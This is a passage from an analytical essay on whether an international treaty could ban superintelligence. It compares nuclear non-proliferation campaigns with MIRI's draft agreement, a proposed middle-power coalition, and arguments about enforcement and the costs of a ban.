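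The NPT dealt with a similar suspicion by offering a trade. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes access to nuclear power as compensation for states that gave up the bomb. A superintelligence treaty could offer access to AI well below the limit. That might win votes in the General Assembly, but experience with autonomous weapons shows that large majorities there do not lead to a treaty unless supporters are willing to negotiate without the states that object.

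### A treaty without the leading powers

ICAN did not need the nuclear-armed states to join because its treaty aimed first to discredit their weapons. A country that joined was no worse off if France stayed out. A superintelligence ban is meant to prevent anyone from building the technology, so a single developer outside it could defeat its purpose for everyone.

According to Scher and colleagues, if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Finke similarly puts China about seven months behind. Scher and colleagues say that if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. On these figures, a treaty that covered a hundred countries but not the United States or China would hardly delay superintelligence.

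The NPT has a good record for a treaty on nuclear weapons, but a treaty on superintelligence might not survive a single failure. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that virtually every other invention of the 1940s has spread around the world, while only nine countries have nuclear weapons. About two dozen more have kept some ability to build them. Still, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb despite the NPT, which amounts to four failures in more than fifty years.

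Campaigners have two main replies. The first is that no government would race towards something it expected to kill its own people. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argues this in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers, "Not if they understand the threat." It gives the example of North Korea, which built nuclear weapons against international law but has never used them, because it knows nobody would win a nuclear war.

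North Korea's example supports only half of the claim. The country has refrained from using its nuclear weapons, but it did build them, and a superintelligence treaty would have to prevent building. A leader can keep a bomb without using it, but the campaigners themselves say a superintelligence might not stay contained.

Fear also gives a government little reason to stop alone. Suppose a government thinks that superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it, and that its rival will build it regardless. Stopping alone would do little to lower that risk, and would give the rival the advantage if humanity survived. If the government could be sure that its rival would stop too, stopping would remove nearly all of the danger. A frightened government therefore has a strong reason to sign an agreement it can verify, but not necessarily to hold back without one.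 Leaders who put the risk at 1 per cent may prefer to gamble, as President Trump's talk of winning superintelligence suggests.

Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing. They argue that the United States should avoid provoking China and should work on safety both alone and with other countries. If they are right, there is still time to reach an agreement before each side is convinced the other will never stop.

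Campaigners also point to the supply chain for AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty explains that most of these chips follow Nvidia's designs and are made by TSMC in Taiwan on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Chatham House likewise calls ASML's dominance unmatched and sees it as a source of leverage for the Netherlands. No middle power had comparable leverage over the nuclear arsenals of the United States or Russia. But ASML can only slow the supply of new chips, and companies could go on training AI with the enormous number they already own.

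### Stigma, money and time

ICAN tried to stigmatise nuclear weapons, which ordinary people never use and already associate with Hiroshima. Even so, it is hard to find any effect of the stigma on nuclear arsenals. AI is a familiar product that many people like, so campaigners would have to direct the stigma at the attempt to build superintelligence, not at ordinary chatbots. Companies could make this difficult by describing each new model as just a better assistant.

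Stigma may still work faster on AI companies than on governments, as the quick concessions at KAIST and Google suggest, though Google's did not last. Nuclear laboratories also need talented people, but they do not lose them to nearby competitors as AI companies can.

The effect of financial pressure on a company depends on whether investors can leave cheaply and whether the company needs their money. Investors could sell their shares in nuclear weapons producers at little loss, but the producers did not need their money. AI developers rely heavily on private capital, so a widespread refusal to invest or lend would hurt them badly. But technology companies make up a large part of most pension funds, and investors hope to make fortunes from AI, so a trustee who sold AI shares might have to explain years of poor returns.

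Campaigners also have less time. Most of the campaigning against superintelligence began in 2023. At the landmine campaign's pace, it would produce a treaty in 2028 that took effect in 2030. At ICAN's pace, the treaty would come in 2033 and take effect in 2037. Scher and colleagues report that some independent experts' median estimates of when AI will automate its own research fall between 2028 and 2033. Such forecasts could be far too early. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 researchers in which the estimate was a 50 per cent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though many people now expect this within a decade.

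Governments can move faster after a shock. Hatz describes research on the period from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously considered giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. The United States presented one such proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. It failed partly because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve American dominance. An AI treaty could fail for the same reason if China saw it as a way to preserve the American lead.

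### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty starts with the United States and China, which ICAN's approach would leave until last. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which other powerful states might later join. The council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. The TPNW, by contrast, gives its members equal rights. MIRI took more from the NPT than from the TPNW, including the form of its preamble and first article, and the idea that states which accept the limits keep access to safer uses of the technology.

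The limits depend on how many arithmetical operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Type of training | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| New model | 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| New model | Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 | Prohibited |

By 2025, developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10^25 operations each. The draft would therefore prohibit new training at a tenth of that scale but let people keep using existing models.

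To enforce this, governments would have to find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored buildings. The rule would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each monitored training run on site. The treaty's members could also demand inspections at short notice, and they would protect whistleblowers.

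The limit is 16 chips because a small unmonitored cluster could break the rules only very slowly. One H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At half their maximum speed, 16 of them would need about fifteen days to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and four years to reach 10^24.

Better methods would change that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years it would have fallen by a factor of 81, so the small cluster could do in about eighteen days what once took four years. This is why MIRI would also restrict research on more efficient training and better AI chips, whereas ICAN never had to ask governments to stop people from publishing physics research. MIRI thinks its restriction is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary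 skills.

Some of the draft may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues warn that governments must stop AI development before anyone trains AI that can substantially automate AI research. After that, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this automation are arguably visible, because developers now depend on AI to write code.

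If a country outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with trade restrictions and sanctions. As a last resort, they could attack the facility by cyber or military means, subject to a review of whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. An ICAN-style coalition would find such attacks hard to support, because ICAN's partners promise to work non-violently and many come from peace and humanitarian groups. A treaty that authorises bombing a data centre might lose their support. MIRI argues, however, that frightened states might attack anyway and that agreed rules would make this less likely.

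MIRI expects governments to accept all this in stages. In its suggested sequence, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips at home. They then set up secure communication channels and warn each other about large training runs. They agree on binding limits only after testing inspection methods together. A state could withdraw after twelve months' notice, during which the others would try to make sure that it could not build superintelligence afterwards. Finke, whose treaty could not physically stop a member, recommends only four months, because somebody has already built a frontier data centre in about that time and members would need to react.

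### A treaty that middle powers could start

A second proposal is meant to combine ICAN's independence from the great powers with real pressure on them. Middle powers would agree among themselves to prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. The agreement would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population.

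Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and would limit imports of their AI services. If an outsider's research crossed specified lines, all members would tighten the restrictions together, first with targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would work alongside an inspection system like MIRI's. As more countries joined, the economic losses from staying out would grow, until one superpower found it worthwhile to join and left the other isolated.

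The TPNW's members would be natural recruits for such a coalition. On the International Monetary Fund's figures for 2026, the treaty's 75 parties produce about $12 trillion a year out of a world total of $128 trillion, or about 9.5 per cent, which is less than half the required share. The fund has no figure for Cuba or three tiny members, but including them would change the result by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. The parties do meet the population requirement, with roughly 1.8 billion people by UN estimates, or nearly 22 per cent of the world's population. Beyond Nuclear's *Majority of the world now signed on to TPNW* notes that five of the ten most populous countries have signed or joined the treaty.

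| Possible coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Meets both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPNW parties | 9.5% | 22% | No |
| TPNW parties and signatories | 13% | 31% | No |
| European Union, Britain and Japan | 25% | 8% | No |
| TPNW parties, European Union, Britain and Japan | 33% | 29% | Yes |

Even if all 101 countries that have signed or joined the TPNW also joined this agreement, it would not take effect, because their combined GDP would be about $9 trillion too low. Rich countries could not bring it into force by themselves either, because they have too few people. Most of the governments that could supply the missing GDP rejected the nuclear ban. Germany and Japan together would close the gap, but both rely on American nuclear weapons.

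If Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, which are all important to the chip industry, joined those 101 states, the coalition would have almost exactly 20 per cent of world GDP and some control over the supply of advanced chips. But the United States helps to defend all four. Taiwan is also not a member of the United Nations, so a treaty open only to UN members would exclude the place where TSMC makes most of these chips.

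Passing the threshold would still leave the coalition much weaker than its targets. The United States and China produce 42 per cent of world GDP, more than twice the minimum for the coalition. A critic of the proposal pointed out that Washington could pressure members one at a time, roughly as it did with its NATO allies before the 2016 vote on nuclear negotiations. The designers replied that the treaty could impose heavy penalties for defecting, but conceded that it would work only if governments were deeply convinced of the danger. They also warned that a superpower which believed superintelligence was close might accept almost any economic loss.

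Forethought, a research organisation, gives the opposite advice to liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. It suggests they help the United States beat China and use America's need for them to avoid being left behind. A government that thinks superintelligence is inevitable would find this safer than a trade war with both superpowers. But if the main danger is losing control of AI, this plan would serve a country badly, because it would suffer with everyone else even after helping to win the race.

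### Whether anyone could enforce a ban

Critics who think a ban unenforceable usually start with the technology. Several in Hatz's review point out that AI is digital, hard to detect and mostly in private hands. A nuclear programme needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure, whereas a thief could copy a trained model onto a disk. MIRI's focus on chips answers much of this objection as long as advanced AI needs thousands of them. Scher and colleagues admit that other ways of building AI might need far less computing power, and that their agreement would not work if these succeeded.

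Even a perfect inspection system could detect cheating but not stop it. Finke thinks great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless members could remotely shut down each other's chips. In Arms Control Wonk, Krepon blames the failure of the 1928 pact against war on rising powers that were not interested in preserving the status quo. China might be similarly uninterested in a treaty that stopped it from overtaking the United States.

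An imperfect ban could still be worth having. If it delayed superintelligence by ten years before someone broke it, researchers would have that much longer to work on safety, which would help if they could make progress without building more powerful systems. The danger is that the developer who broke the ban would be one who cared little about the law, and probably little about safety.

### Whether a ban would do harm

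Other critics think a ban might work but object that it would delay any cures, cheap energy or other benefits that superintelligence could bring. Scher and colleagues accept this delay as a drawback, along with losses to industry and the risk that inspectors would leak secrets.

The disagreement depends on how many deaths superintelligence would prevent, how long a ban would delay it, and how much the ban would lower the chance of extinction. A rough calculation shows how these compare. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of these deaths, a ban that delayed it by ten years would lead to 60 million deaths. Since about 8.2 billion people are alive, the ban would on average save more of them than that if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, the threshold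 would be about 3.7 points. MIRI thinks a halt might last for decades, and a thirty-year delay would raise the two thresholds to about 2 and 11 points.

This leaves out future generations, whose interests favour caution if they count, and all the benefits of AI other than longer lives. But it shows why a high estimate of the risk is not enough to justify a ban. Someone could think superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and still oppose a treaty that would only move the work to a secret laboratory, because the risk would hardly fall.

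A ban could also give governments dangerous powers. To enforce MIRI's draft treaty, they would track researchers, monitor training runs and gather computing hardware into a few places. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. Their comparison is fair if superintelligence is coming soon and someone can control it. If it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for a long time before they benefited from it.

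Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to build superintelligence could also lead to war, because states would struggle to judge each other's AI and might fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. A treaty with good inspections would reduce that uncertainty. But attacking a nuclear-armed state to enforce it could start the war the treaty was meant to prevent, and the two states most likely to build superintelligence both have nuclear weapons.

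Some people who share the campaigners' fears would prefer to go slowly. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries would move towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Compared with a ban, this would preserve more of the benefits and require less of governments. But governments would have to decide when the next step had become too dangerous while companies kept building more powerful systems. Under either a slowdown or a ban, the two governments would need much the same knowledge of where the chips are and how they are being used, so they could start inspections before choosing between them.
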